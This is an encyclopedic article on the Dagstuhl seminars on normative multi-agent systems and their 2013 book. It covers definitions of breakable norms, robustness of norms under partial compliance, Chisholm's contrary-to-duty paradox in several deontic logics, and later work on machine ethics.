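# The Dagstuhl seminars on normative multi-agent systems and the book that came from them

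## What normative multi-agent systems are, and the seminars of 2007 and 2009

A normative multi-agent system is a group of interacting, autonomous computer programs, called agents, together with rules that they ought to follow but can break. Each agent has goals and chooses its own actions. Different parties often build the agents for different purposes, as with software traders in an electronic market. The rules are called norms. Most norms oblige, forbid or permit something ("a buyer must pay within thirty days"), and some define what counts as what within the group ("a click on this button counts as a signature").

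The field began with the idea that societies of programs might need norms for much the same reasons human societies do. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) adopted a dictionary definition of a norm, "a principle of right action binding upon the members of a group". They described the underlying problem as making the whole system efficient while respecting each agent's autonomy, which would be lost if efficiency were achieved through central control.

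The same three researchers organised the first workshop on the subject in Hatfield, England, in April 2005. The second took place in March 2007 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a country house in south-west Germany that hosts week-long, invitation-only seminars on computer science. Researchers met there again in 2009 and in 2012, when they drafted an open-access book.

### Why the rules have to be breakable

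A programmer's first instinct is to enforce a norm by making it impossible to violate, which is called regimentation. For example, a railway that forbids travel without a ticket can put its platforms behind gates that open only for a valid ticket, as many metros do. Alternatively, it can let anyone board and send inspectors to fine passengers who have no ticket. Passengers can then violate the norm, and the railway enforces it by detecting and punishing violations.

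A ticket gate can enforce a prohibition by blocking an action. Obligations are harder to enforce, because you can't force an autonomous agent to take an action it doesn't want to take. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013), the book from the 2012 seminar, explains this difference and also uses the example of the ticket gate. A seller who wants to be paid can only attach consequences to non-payment, such as withholding delivery or refusing further business. The buyer weighs those consequences and may still decide not to pay.

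An older argument comes from the computer scientists John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa, whom Boella and colleagues quote from 1993. A specification describes what a system is supposed to do, and Meyer and Wieringa complained that "often illegal behavior is just ruled out by specification". Such a specification has no place for a sentence that begins "if a passenger does travel without a ticket...". The bad case doesn't exist in it, so nothing can follow from the bad case: no fine, no repair, no report to a human. And in a real system the bad case turns up anyway, because somebody jumps the gate. Their remedy was deontic logic, the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition, which marks behaviour as legal or illegal without deleting the illegal part. A designer can then write obligations that apply only after a breach. (Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations.)

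This is what people in the field mean when they call norms soft constraints. Norms also differ from constraints because they include permissions. A prohibition is at least roughly like a constraint on what an agent does, but a permission to open a file doesn't constrain the agent who holds it, so a designer working only with constraints has no obvious way to express the permission.

Even a designer who could regiment everything might not want to. In *Ten Challenges for Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008) follow the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi in warning that norms are general directives, which can't cover every case or avoid every conflict with other norms. Sometimes the system as a whole does better if an agent breaks the rule. For example, a ticket gate that always enforces the fare rule would block a passenger without a ticket who is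 fleeing a fire. They add that a growing number of violations typically calls for changing or removing the norm rather than enforcing it more strictly. That seems too quick for a railway, where more fare-dodging may only mean fewer inspectors. But the idea that violations carry information has lasted. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose to sanction some disobedience and also log it as a signal for reform. They would sanction trolls too, but exclude them from the reform process.

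### Two definitions

The 2007 seminar ran from 18 to 23 March and was partly intended to close a gap between deontic logicians and researchers on multi-agent systems. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's announcement for participants, *Normative Multi-agent Systems* (2007), the logicians kept to one formal language, while the multi-agent researchers used anything from game theory to software specification languages, and many were developing ad hoc theories of their own.

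The participants started from a definition that had come out of the 2005 workshop and later became known as the norm-change definition. It requires a multi-agent system together with normative systems. The system must represent its norms explicitly, and each agent chooses for itself whether to obey them. The normative systems also set out how agents may change the norms, and how far such changes can go. Boella and colleagues had rejected an earlier definition by Andrew Jones and José Carmo, which did allow for violations, partly because it gave agents no control over the set of norms. A metro with perfect gates falls outside the norm-change definition because passengers cannot choose whether to follow the fare rules, and a railway whose passengers have no say in those rules may not fit it either.

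After four days of discussion, the participants agreed on a different wording, the mechanism-design definition. Under this definition, a normative multi-agent system is organised by means of mechanisms "to represent, communicate, distribute, detect, create, modify, and enforce norms", plus mechanisms for deliberating about norms and detecting when agents violate or fulfil them. Boella and colleagues include communication because an agent that joins an open system may not know the norms, and detection because norms can also emerge among the agents themselves. In that case, the designer can't leave all the enforcing to the infrastructure.

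The 2007 definition does not quite match its label, mechanism design. In economics, that term means choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce the outcome the designer wants, but the definition mentions no players, payoffs or outcomes. It also drops the explicit statement that agents may disobey, though it implies this by mentioning the detection of violations.

The account of where norms come from did change. In the view that Boella and colleagues call legalistic, norms are imposed from above to regulate agents that comply mainly because they fear sanctions. In the interactionist view, norms emerge from below, out of regularities that agents maintain because their goals coincide or because they feel part of a group, and blame or exclusion often takes the place of formal punishment. When the participants voted on which applications to aim for, over half the votes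 went to social settings such as the virtual world Second Life, and under a fifth went to electronic commerce with central institutions.

The favourite illustration came from EverQuest, an online game run by Sony. Sony had meant one monster, the Sleeper, to be unkillable, and gave it an enormous number of hit points. Close to 200 players banded together and nearly killed it. Sony rescued the monster, lost a good deal of the players' trust, and let them win the next day. The winning fight took about three hours and involved about 170 to 180 players from the server's top three guilds. The example shows guilds putting aside their differences and cooperating in a way that Sony had not planned for. It is weaker as evidence about norms, since killing a monster breaks no rule that the players had accepted.

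Boella and colleagues also ranked systems by how much say the agents have over norms:

- At level 1 a designer imposes the norms and the system enforces them automatically.
- At level 2 the system represents norms explicitly, so that agents can communicate and negotiate about them.
- At level 3 agents can add and remove norms, following rules for doing so.
- Level 4 is the social reality of the interactionist view.
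- At level 5 norms create "a new moral reality".

They placed the systems of 2008 at levels 1 to 3. Machine ethics is research on building machines whose decisions take moral considerations into account. In their view it did not reach level 5, because it dealt with how agents decide in the context of norms, a question that arises at every level.

### What the ten guidelines ask of a designer

Two definitions of normative multi-agent systems had appeared in two years, so designers had to choose between them. In *Normative Systems in Computer Science*, Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2009) drew up ten guidelines for the 2009 seminar and grouped them by origin.

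Three guidelines come from the norm-change definition. Designers should state which definition of a normative multi-agent system they are using and why, explain why norms are a kind of soft constraint that deserves special analysis, and explain why and how norms can change while the system runs. For the railway, the designer would explain why fare rules and inspectors work better than a gate, and who may change the fare rules once trains are running.

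Three more come from the mechanism-design definition. The designer should discuss norms as a mechanism in a game-theoretic setting, where each agent considers what the others will do. An example is whether passengers will still buy tickets once they work out how rarely inspectors come. The designer should also clarify the norms' role in the system and relate the word "norm" to its use in the legal, social or moral literature.

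The remaining four draw on philosophy. Designers should use norms not only to control agents' behavior but also, for instance, to resolve dilemmas or to coordinate. They should distinguish norms from the obligations, prohibitions and permissions that go with them. For example, "passengers must hold a ticket" is a standing rule, and it produces an obligation on a particular passenger this morning. They should consider regulative norms, which tell agents what to do, alongside other kinds, such as norms that define what counts as a ticket. Finally, they should use the deontic paradoxes only as illustrations. These paradoxes, which logicians had studied for decades, are small sets of ordinary-sounding sentences that come out contradictory or absurd in standard deontic logic.

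The first six guidelines use the verbs motivate, make explicit, explain, discuss, clarify and relate. A designer could follow all six and still build a system that works badly. The list is at least as much a standard for writing papers as for engineering, which makes some sense because authors in the field used the same word for different things.

### The seminar of March 2009

The second Dagstuhl seminar ran from 15 to 20 March 2009. Guido Boella of Turin, Pablo Noriega of Barcelona, Gabriella Pigozzi of Luxembourg and Harko Verhagen of Stockholm organised it. Their report, Schloss Dagstuhl's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2009), counts 44 participants of more than 80 people invited, though the list of names has only 42. Each paper had a discussant, who read it and sent comments to its authors in advance, then commented on the talk before the general debate. Young researchers and women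 had priority as presenters and discussants. Talks ended at half past three, and the participants then split into four groups to compare the week's papers with the challenges set in 2007.

The organisers noticed two shifts. Interest had moved from applications like Second Life towards norm compliance, detection and enforcement. Argumentation theory had also come into use as a method, while deontic logic had become less prominent, with traditional modal approaches showing "some limitations". Modal logic adds operators such as "it is necessary that" to ordinary logic, and standard deontic logic is the branch that uses the operator "it is obligatory that". Argumentation theory is a way of working out which conclusions survive when arguments attack one another. The organisers said that the right method, if there was one, probably depended on the question.

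The abstracts that Boella, Noriega and colleagues (2009) gathered in *09121 Abstracts Collection* clearly show the shift in subject. Mehdi Dastani and co-workers presented a programming language in which the designer specifies norms and how to enforce them through monitoring, regimentation and sanctions. Tina Balke offered a taxonomy of ways to ensure compliance. Second Life came up again, this time as a place to detect violations. Stephen Cranefield and Guannan Li had connected it to a program that checks avatars' actions against a user's expectations and notifies the user when somebody fulfils or violates one.

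The shift in method is harder to confirm. Sanjay Modgil and Michael Luck used argumentation to settle conflicts between an agent's desires and the system's norms. In their framework, a reward or punishment supplies an argument for or against complying, and agents can then argue about whether the punishment is enough to motivate anyone. Sindhu Joseph and Henry Prakken proposed a coherence-based dialogue protocol for agreeing on norms and compared it with argumentation systems. But at least four other abstracts, on changing norms, incomplete regulations, institutional facts and collective acceptance, rely on modal logic.

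Two participants in both seminars later co-edited the 2013 book. One of them, Guido Governatori, then working in Brisbane, builds normative reasoning on defeasible logic, whose rules hold unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats them. According to *07122 Abstracts Collection* (Boella, Verhagen and van der Torre, 2007), he and Antonino Rotolo described agents in this logic for the 2007 seminar and examined the "social agent", whose obligations prevail over its intentions. They found that the idea of a social agent either requires more complex computation or has philosophical drawbacks. In 2009 they turned to checking compliance, which they treated as a relation between two specifications, one for carrying out a process and one for regulating it.

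Leendert (Leon) van der Torre, of the University of Luxembourg, contributed to both definitions and to the ten guidelines. He had developed input/output logic with David Makinson, in which norms are rules that take facts as input and give obligations as output, and had worked with Boella on a game-theoretic approach to normative systems. He also helped design BOID, an agent architecture that combines beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. The agents Governatori and Rotolo described in 2007 follow BOID, so their work was already connected to his.

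### How many agents must comply, and which ones

*Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) examines whether a rule still achieves its purpose when some agents will break it whatever the designer does. Thomas Ågotnes presented the work at the 2009 seminar, but it was not a product of Dagstuhl, having appeared at a conference in Portugal the year before. The paper starts from the weaknesses of the usual remedies. A designer can't always make compliance the rational choice. Penalties require someone to notice the breach and someone with the power to punish it, which is hard across borders. And some agents fail to comply because a message got lost, or because they are viruses.

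Their model is a map of states connected by arrows, where each arrow represents one action by one agent. A norm is a set of forbidden arrows that leaves every state at least one legal way out. The designer's objective is a statement about how the system unfolds, such as "every agent always gets its turn eventually". To check whether the objective holds when only some agents comply, they delete those agents' forbidden arrows, leave all other arrows in place, and test the objective on what remains.

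In symbols, K is the map, η the norm, φ the objective, and K † (η ↾ C) the map after the agents in a coalition C have complied. The first notion of robustness concerns particular coalitions:

- C is sufficient if K † (η ↾ C′) satisfies φ for every coalition C′ that contains C. The objective holds once the members of C comply, whatever the others do.
- C is necessary if every C′ for which K † (η ↾ C′) satisfies φ contains C. The objective fails as soon as one member of C defects.

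Their example is a computer room at a conference, with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent a needs the printer and a PC, b the printer and a scanner, c a scanner and a PC, and d only a scanner. They act in turn. The norm is that an agent holding everything it needs must release it all on its next turn, and the objective is that every agent always gets served eventually.

| Agents that comply | What the others can do | Everyone served? |
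|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | d keeps one scanner; b and c share the other | Yes |
| a, b, d | c keeps one scanner; b and d share the other | Yes |
| a, c, d | b keeps the printer, and a waits forever | No |
| b, c, d | a keeps the printer, and b waits forever | No |
| a, b | c and d keep both scanners, and b waits forever | No |

So a and b are both necessary but not sufficient together, and adding either c or d is enough. Three compliant agents may succeed or fail, depending on which three they are.

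The second notion depends only on how many agents comply. A norm is k-sufficient if the compliance of any k agents secures the objective. It is k-necessary if the objective never holds with fewer than k complying, and k-robust if it is both. Its resilience is the largest number of agents that can defect, whoever they are, with the objective still secured. In the computer room the resilience is zero, since a single defector might be a or b. If a goes home, any two of the remaining three agents suffice and the resilience rises to one.

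In a simpler case, four agents share the three PCs and need nothing else. If two agents defect and each keeps a PC forever, the two compliant agents still take turns on the third. Three defectors can take all the PCs and leave the fourth agent with none. The norm is therefore 2-robust, and its resilience is 4 − 2 = 2.

Many real safety arguments fit neither notion. Ågotnes and colleagues give the example of a plant that won't overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. Their third notion covers such cases with a coalition predicate, a logical formula that is true of exactly those coalitions whose compliance secures the objective. In this example, the formula is true of any coalition that includes at least one sensor and either a relief valve or the shutdown. Such formulas can express any pattern of robustness, though in the worst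 case their length grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Checking these properties is co-NP-complete in general, which means that every known method can take exponential time on bad cases. One reason is that extra compliance can defeat the objective. If the objective is that something should remain possible, each additional agent that obeys the law removes arrows from the map and may remove the last route to it, so testing C alone doesn't show whether C is sufficient. Extra compliance can't defeat an objective that must hold on every possible course of events, like the one in the computer room, so a single efficient check of C is enough.

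The model has no sanctions, no monitoring and no way of changing norms. In the journal version, *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009) explain that they left these out to keep the results general. As a result, a compliant agent in the model is in effect regimented, because its forbidden arrows are removed, while a defector is unconstrained. The model does not address how to make a defector comply. A designer who already knows which agents are reliable can use it to ask whether any norm would work if only those agents were sure to comply. Answering that question is even harder than checking a given norm, because it means searching over all possible norms as well as all the ways the remaining agents might behave.

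## The 2012 seminar and the book of 2013

The organisers of the third seminar, which ran from 11 to 16 March 2012, planned a book from the start. Giulia Andrighetto of Rome, Guido Governatori, Pablo Noriega and Leon van der Torre wanted it to become "a standard reference in the field", according to Schloss Dagstuhl's report on the meeting. They invited some forty specialists to write short position papers on seven topics. The papers were reviewed, contributors to the same topic discussed them, and the organisers encouraged everyone to write new ones. The report lists 44 participants. Each had five minutes to present their work in a morning session. In the afternoons they split into seven working groups, and each group drafted a document during the week.

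Those documents grew into the seven chapters of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, which Schloss Dagstuhl published on 29 April 2013 with the four organisers as editors. The project had become less ambitious by then. The editors write in the preface that the book is "not a state of the art of normative multi-agent systems", and that it doesn't systematically describe the key concepts or collect the main challenges, though readers will find something of each.

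The chapters don't quite match the working groups. One group worked on compliance, meaning how norms enter an agent's reasoning and what kind of agent architecture this requires, but that group has no chapter of its own. Parts of its subject appear in chapter 5, which covers the mental mechanisms behind compliance, and in chapter 1, which poses the problems of how to check that a system complies with the norms that apply to it and how to design one that will. The book ends instead with a chapter on applications, which has 22 authors.

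### A third definition, from the social sciences

Chapter 1 of the Schloss Dagstuhl book, by Tina Balke and six co-authors, keeps the norm-change and mechanism-design definitions and adds a social one. Under the social definition, restrictions on agents' patterns of behaviour govern a normative multi-agent system, and these restrictions are "actively or passively transmitted and have a social function and impact". Norms may emerge among the agents, or a designer may create them in advance. They should also meet three conditions:

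- Contextual: the norm applies only in certain situations, as driving rules apply only in traffic.
- Prescriptive: anyone who knows the norm also knows that others can hold them to account for breaking it.
- Followable: agents are physically able both to do and not to do whatever the norm is about.

If a ticket gate made it truly impossible to travel without a ticket, the fare rule behind it would fail the condition that norms be followable. Balke and colleagues don't think real gates go that far, since a passenger can break the barrier. Regimentation on a railway is therefore a matter of degree. Software comes closer to full regimentation, because a programmer can sometimes remove an action altogether.

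The chapter also borrows a distinction from the philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Maj Bonnevier-Tuomela. R-norms come from an authority, or from a body that may act for the group, such as a legislature or the operator of a platform. S-norms rest on mutual belief: people think that a situation calls for certain behaviour, and they expect others to think so too. British drivers kept to the left by convention before the law required it. The difference matters to an agent that joins a system from outside. It can read the r-norms if somebody has published them, but it has to infer the s-norms from what others do, and not every regularity is a norm. (Everybody eats and sleeps, as Balke and colleagues observe, but not by convention.)

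They distinguish permission from power with an example from the logician David Makinson. A church forbids its priests to marry a couple of mixed religion unless both promise to bring up the children in its faith. If a priest performs the ceremony without the promise, the marriage is still valid, but his superiors may punish him. He had the power to marry the couple but not the permission. Similarly, a software purchasing agent that exceeds its budget could still bind its company to a valid contract. A system that treats every forbidden action as void cannot represent either case.

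Some norms apply to a group's joint behaviour, for example a ban on gatherings of more than three people. Balke and colleagues consider such norms under-studied. They point out that agents might form a group to gain a permission, or stay out of one to escape a prohibition, without violating any norm.

### The Chisholm paradox

Standard deontic logic goes wrong on contrary-to-duty obligations, such as a fare-dodger's duty to pay a fine. Chapter 2, by Jan Broersen and ten co-authors, illustrates this with a set of sentences that goes back to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm in 1963:

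1. You should help.
2. If you help, you should say that you will.
3. If you don't help, you should not say that you will.
4. You don't help.

Most people conclude that you should not say you will help, and they see no contradiction here. Each sentence also seems to add something the others don't.

Standard deontic logic writes Op for "it ought to be that p". Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, set out its two axioms, which it adds to ordinary propositional logic:

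- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional ought to hold and its "if" part ought to hold, then its "then" part ought to hold.
- D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

Let h stand for "you help" and t for "you tell them you will". Lines 1 to 4 below follow the translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* describes as the most natural.

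| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oh | Sentence 1 |
| 2 | O(h → t) | Sentence 2 |
| 3 | ¬h → O¬t | Sentence 3 |
| 4 | ¬h | Sentence 4 |
| 5 | Oh → Ot | Line 2 and axiom K |
| 6 | Ot | Lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O¬t | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | Ot ∧ O¬t | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | ¬(Ot ∧ O¬t) | Axiom D |

Lines 8 and 9 contradict each other. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an agent that reasoned this way could conclude that it ought to do anything at all.

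The obvious repair is to translate the sentences differently, since line 2 puts the O in front of the whole conditional and line 3 puts it inside. If sentence 2 becomes h → Ot, line 5 no longer follows, but the new formula follows from line 4 alone, because a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. If sentence 3 instead becomes O(¬h → ¬t), it follows from line 1 alone, because wherever you do help, any claim about what happens if you don't is trivially true. Line 1 also yields O(¬h → t), so the logic gives no guidance to somebody who has failed to help. Both repairs remove the contradiction by making an informative sentence redundant.

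A more promising idea, which Bengt Hansson developed in the 1960s, is to rank situations from better to worse. The formula O(t | h) then means that t holds in all the best situations where h holds. In Chisholm's example, the ranking from best to worst is helping and saying so, helping without saying so, doing neither, and saying you will help but not doing it. This ranking makes all three norms true without contradiction. But Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that in this logic O¬t doesn't follow from O(¬t | ¬h) and the fact ¬h (sentence 4), so an agent could know both the rule and the fact and still be unable to work out what to do.

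Five of chapter 2's authors also helped write *Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, 2013), a survey that calls "standard deontic logic" a misnomer because it is "no longer considered a standard".

### Two logics that avoid the contradiction

Input/output logic, by Makinson and van der Torre, starts from the idea that norms are neither true nor false. ("Leave the room!" isn't true or false either.) It represents a norm as a pair (a, x), which means that if a is the case, x ought to be. Given a set of norms G and a set of facts A, the simplest way to compute the obligations is

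out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

Here Cn adds to a set all its logical consequences, and G( ) collects the x of every norm whose condition a is in the set. So a program takes the facts, draws their consequences, applies every norm whose condition they meet, and draws the consequences of the result.

Chisholm's norms are (⊤, h), (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. The only fact is ¬h, so (⊤, h) and (¬h, ¬t) apply, and the output contains h and ¬t. The output is consistent, but it includes an obligation to help for somebody who isn't going to help. A stronger version of the operation feeds outputs back in as inputs. In that version h also triggers (h, t), and the output again contains both t and ¬t.

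The remedy is to find the largest subsets of the norms whose output is consistent with the facts, and to keep only what all of those subsets output. Any subset that contains (⊤, h) outputs h, which contradicts ¬h. Without that norm, the other two remain and output ¬t, so you should not say you will help, as intended. No norm is redundant either, because the output is h when there are no facts, t follows when you help, and ¬t follows when you don't.

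One drawback is that once you have failed to help, the duty to help disappears from the output. The norm is still in G, so a program can find the breach by computing what the norms require before any facts come in and comparing that with what happened. An inspector would need this extra step, though an agent deciding what to do next may not.

Whether outputs should count as inputs also depends on who has to act, as two examples from Makinson show. In the first, a style guide requires 12-point type if the text area is 25 by 15 centimetres, and 10-point references if the type is 12-point. One author controls all of these settings, so it makes sense to chain the two rules. In the second, John owes Peter $1,000, and Peter must write a receipt if John pays. It would be odd to tell Peter to write the receipt now because John ought to pay. Pigozzi and van der Torre conclude that when agents reason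 about their duties, they can assume their own compliance but not anyone else's.

Governatori's approach is defeasible deontic logic, which adds obligations to the defeasible logic he was already using in 2007. Governatori (2018), in *Practical normative reasoning with defeasible deontic logic*, presents it as a "computationally oriented formalism" and illustrates it with legal examples. In this logic, a rule yields its conclusion if its conditions hold and no conflicting rule stands in the way. Chisholm's example becomes:

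- r1: ⇒ Oh
- r2: h ⇒ Ot
- r3: ¬h ⇒ O¬t
- Fact: ¬h

Rule r1 has no conditions, so it yields Oh. Rule r3 yields O¬t. Rule r2 doesn't apply, because its condition is that you actually help, and the logic can derive only that you ought to. So you ought to help, you don't, and you ought not to say you will. Unlike constrained input/output logic, this logic keeps the broken duty among its conclusions.

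A designer who thinks that the duty to help carries a duty to say so can replace r2 with Oh ⇒ Ot. Then two applicable rules conflict, and the logic derives neither conclusion unless the designer gives one rule priority. If r3 has priority, the answer is again O¬t. So the logic avoids the contradiction by itself, but in this version the right answer depends on the priority the designer chooses. *A deontic argumentation framework* (Governatori et al.), written by the logic's own developers, describes it as perhaps the most developed of the formalisms with practical applications.

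At the 2012 seminar, Xavier Parent, a co-author of chapter 2, argued that the broader family of methods that includes defeasible logic resolves conflicts in ways that don't suit norms, because norms require a distinction between a violation and an exception. A child who travels free is an exception and has no duty to hold a ticket, while a fare-dodger has that duty and violates it. Governatori's rules can make this distinction, because an exception would defeat r1 and remove Oh, whereas a violation leaves both Oh and ¬h in place. The objection is stronger against constrained input/output logic, where the duty is missing from the output in both cases.

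### Or the sentences leave something out

Chapter 2 also offers a different diagnosis. Ordinary logical inference may not be at fault, and the four sentences may instead hide structure, such as time, agency or intention, that a logician should make explicit. Broersen defended this position at the seminar. If time is made explicit, for example, then until it is settled that you won't help, you ought to help and say that you will, and after that you ought not to say it. Ot and O¬t then hold at different times, and axiom D rules them out only when they hold together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* has one section on temporal solutions and another on solutions based on actions or agents.

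An example from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot suggests that this answer is incomplete. In the example, there ought to be no dog, but there is one. If there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign, and if there is no dog, there ought to be no sign. Nobody in particular has to act, and all the obligations can concern the same moment, so adding times or agents to the formulas does not block the derivation. Pigozzi and van der Torre use the example to argue that time and agency can distract from the central problem.

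They also report that some researchers consider the problem solved because the literature contains many solutions. Yet logicians still test each new deontic logic on it first. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming, to treat norms as constraints that can be pre-empted. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) requires obligations to be consistent with the facts, much as constrained input/output logic does. In its example, a manager who hasn't reviewed the budget ought not to submit it, and her duty to review it holds only when no facts are assumed.

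### Computation, change and applications

Chapter 3 is about how much computation it takes to verify a set of norms, monitor violations and let agents deliberate about norms, since a logic that gives the right answer can still take too long. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's summary of her talk, Natasha Alechina, the chapter's first author, argued that agents should not try to find the schedule that minimises their sanctions, because that takes exponential computation. An agent with twenty obligations competing for its time has more than a million combinations to choose from. She looked instead to programming languages with priorities and deadlines. An agent programmed this way will sometimes incur a sanction it could have avoided, which seems acceptable if it lets the agent decide in time.

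Chapter 4, by Noriega and four co-authors, uses a static model to specify a regulated system and a dynamic model to capture how it operates and evolves. One co-author, Nicoletta Fornara, listed in her seminar talk what designers of open systems must define besides norms. They need data that represent the state of the interaction, rules for how that state changes, a component for monitoring and enforcement, and rules about which events and actions the system can perceive. The rules about perception are easy to forget, but a railway, for example, can't fine passengers for travelling without a ticket if nobody can check tickets.

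Chapter 5 describes the life cycle of a social norm, from how it arises and spreads to how it stabilises and evolves. Andrighetto and Cristiano Castelfranchi, two of its authors, hold that a norm spreads only through people's minds, so researchers have to explain how someone comes to represent a request as a norm. They say that behaviour that communicates without words plays a part, as when a newcomer walks pointedly to the back of a queue.

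Simulation, the subject of chapter 6, lets researchers compare models of norms by running populations of artificial agents. It can test whether a norm would spread, or survive a change in the population, under stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions fit people or software from another company. Harko Verhagen, who co-wrote the chapter, complained that most such models begin with agents who have only individual goals. Tony Savarimuthu, another co-author, suggested looking for norms in records of real behaviour, such as the archives of open-source software projects.

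The applications in chapter 7 include data licensing, wireless grids, virtual worlds and autonomous vehicles. Vehicles are a demanding case for the ideas in the rest of the book because different manufacturers build them, and they have to follow both written traffic law and unwritten customs about who lets whom merge. A car that crosses a solid line to avoid a crash also needs a contrary-to-duty rule, which specifies what it should do after the violation.

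### Dignum's objection

Frank Dignum of Utrecht, a co-author of chapters 1 and 7, asked at the seminar why normative systems are better than others. He thought it unclear what explicit norms add to a design. If they make a system more flexible or modular, he wanted to know how. Designers had no standard way to implement norms, so they could hardly predict how a normative system would behave, let alone show that it would behave better. He argued that the field needed precise answers if people outside it were to use norms.

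One reason for using norms, given in chapter 2 of the Schloss Dagstuhl book, is that in an open system different parties build the agents, so a designer can't inspect them or assume that they share a goal. Norms then serve as a common language without interfering with each agent's internals. This is a good argument for shared rules, but those rules need not include obligations, since an ordinary communication protocol is a set of shared rules without any.

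The book handles modularity better. The requirements that Balke and colleagues take from research on law and AI include a one-to-one match between rules in the formal model and provisions in the source text, with exceptions kept separate. A programmer can then change a single rule when a legislature amends a section. Balke and colleagues acknowledge that this works best where the norms have an official text.

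Chapter 2 adds that formal methods can guarantee consistency, and that an inconsistent framework is as easy to implement as a consistent one. The Chisholm paradox supports this, since logicians found the fault on paper before anyone had built an agent around it. But a consistent set of norms can have bad effects that no consistency check would reveal. Balke and colleagues themselves note that fines can increase violations, because people who pay for a breach may stop feeling that they shouldn't commit it.

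Rob Christiaanse and Joris Hulstijn, who also contributed to chapter 7, came closer to showing a practical benefit in their case study for the seminar, which examined the purchase of public transport services for elderly and disabled people. They argued that fully automated controls lower the cost of ensuring that contractors keep to their contracts, either by preventing misstatements or by producing better evidence for auditors. Better evidence helps to enforce norms that people can break, but preventing misstatements is closer to regimentation and so does little to show the value of such norms.

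The strongest of these answers are about how explicit norms help the designer, who can check and amend them more easily than rules scattered through a program. Dignum also wanted to know how they affect the behaviour of the finished system. Testing that would require building the same system with and without explicit norms, putting the same agents in both, and comparing the results.

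## Machine ethics: later seminars and agents that reason about norms, 2013 to 2026

The first chapter of the 2013 Schloss Dagstuhl book lists several topics that the field had neglected, beginning with moral agency. Philosophers and social scientists had written a great deal about it, but researchers on multi-agent systems had barely started. Some had added obligations to agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, but none had really built moral considerations into an agent's architecture. The chapter gives a practical reason for doing so, which is that people's decisions often depend on concerns such as fairness, so software that trades with people or teaches them needs to take those concerns into account.

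### Desires and moral values

The chapter distinguishes two sources of motivation, desires and moral values. A desire is a mental picture of a pleasant state of affairs that moves the agent to bring it about. For example, somebody who wants sushi imagines eating it at the Japanese restaurant, enjoys the thought, and goes there. An agent holds φ as a moral value, or ideal, if it thinks φ ought to be promoted because φ is good in itself, whether or not φ is pleasant. In a moral choice, desires and moral values together determine the utility of each option.

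The chapter leaves the way of combining them as a question for research. The simplest way would be to add them:

U(a) = D(a) + w · M(a)

Here D(a) is how well option a satisfies the agent's desires, M(a) is how well it serves the agent's moral values, and w is the weight of morality. Suppose the agent can either go out for sushi (D = 5, M = 0) or drive a sick neighbour to hospital (D = 1, M = 3). Sushi scores higher when w = 1 (5 to 4), but driving the neighbour scores higher when w = 2 (7 to 5). The decision therefore depends on w, which the definition of a moral value doesn't determine. The definition also doesn't restrict which values are acceptable, so a trading program that treated its owner's profit as good in itself would count as having a moral value.

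Emiliano Lorini of Toulouse, one of the chapter's authors, had drawn the same distinction between desires and moral values in a talk at the 2012 seminar, according to Schloss Dagstuhl's report. He returned in 2023 to give a talk called "Moral planning agents", though the abstract under that title describes logics for explaining how classifiers reach decisions.

### The seminars of 2015, 2018 and 2023

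The group met again from 22 to 27 March 2015 and planned a handbook. Schloss Dagstuhl's report gives the seminar's themes as social computing, governance and agreement technologies (systems in which software agents negotiate agreements); machine ethics was not a main theme. The contribution closest to the passage on moral agency came from Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo, who represented an agent's preferences as a sequence of acceptable outcomes and used its beliefs and norms to work out which of these were desires, goals or intentions. Schloss Dagstuhl hosted another seminar under the old title from 22 to 27 April 2018. In the same month, the *Journal of Applied Logics* published a special issue on the field, including an article by Rob Christiaanse on ethics and design.

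*Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) describes the seminar of 10 to 14 April 2023, which had a new title and discussed what the study of norms could contribute to AI ethics and explainable AI. Leon van der Torre organised it with Agata Ciabattoni, John Horty and Marija Slavkovik. Ten of the 33 participants, including Governatori and Lorini, had edited or co-written the 2013 book, so there is a documented link between the book and the seminar, at least in the people involved.

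The organisers wanted AI ethics to learn from older fields that deal with concrete cases. In Schloss Dagstuhl's *Normative Reasoning for AI* (2023), the page announcing the seminar, they point to bioethics, which moved away from applying grand moral theories from the top down. Nobody knows which theory is true, and it is often unclear what a theory implies for a complicated case. Ilaria Canavotto, Horty and Eric Pacuit proposed building up a machine's norms piece by piece from decided cases, as common-law courts do, and discussed a robot childminder as a possible application. Louise Dennis had helped to formalise the UK Highway Code and found that even this official text relies on norms it doesn't state. It tells drivers to "be considerate to other road users", and it separates rules they must obey by law from rules they only should obey.

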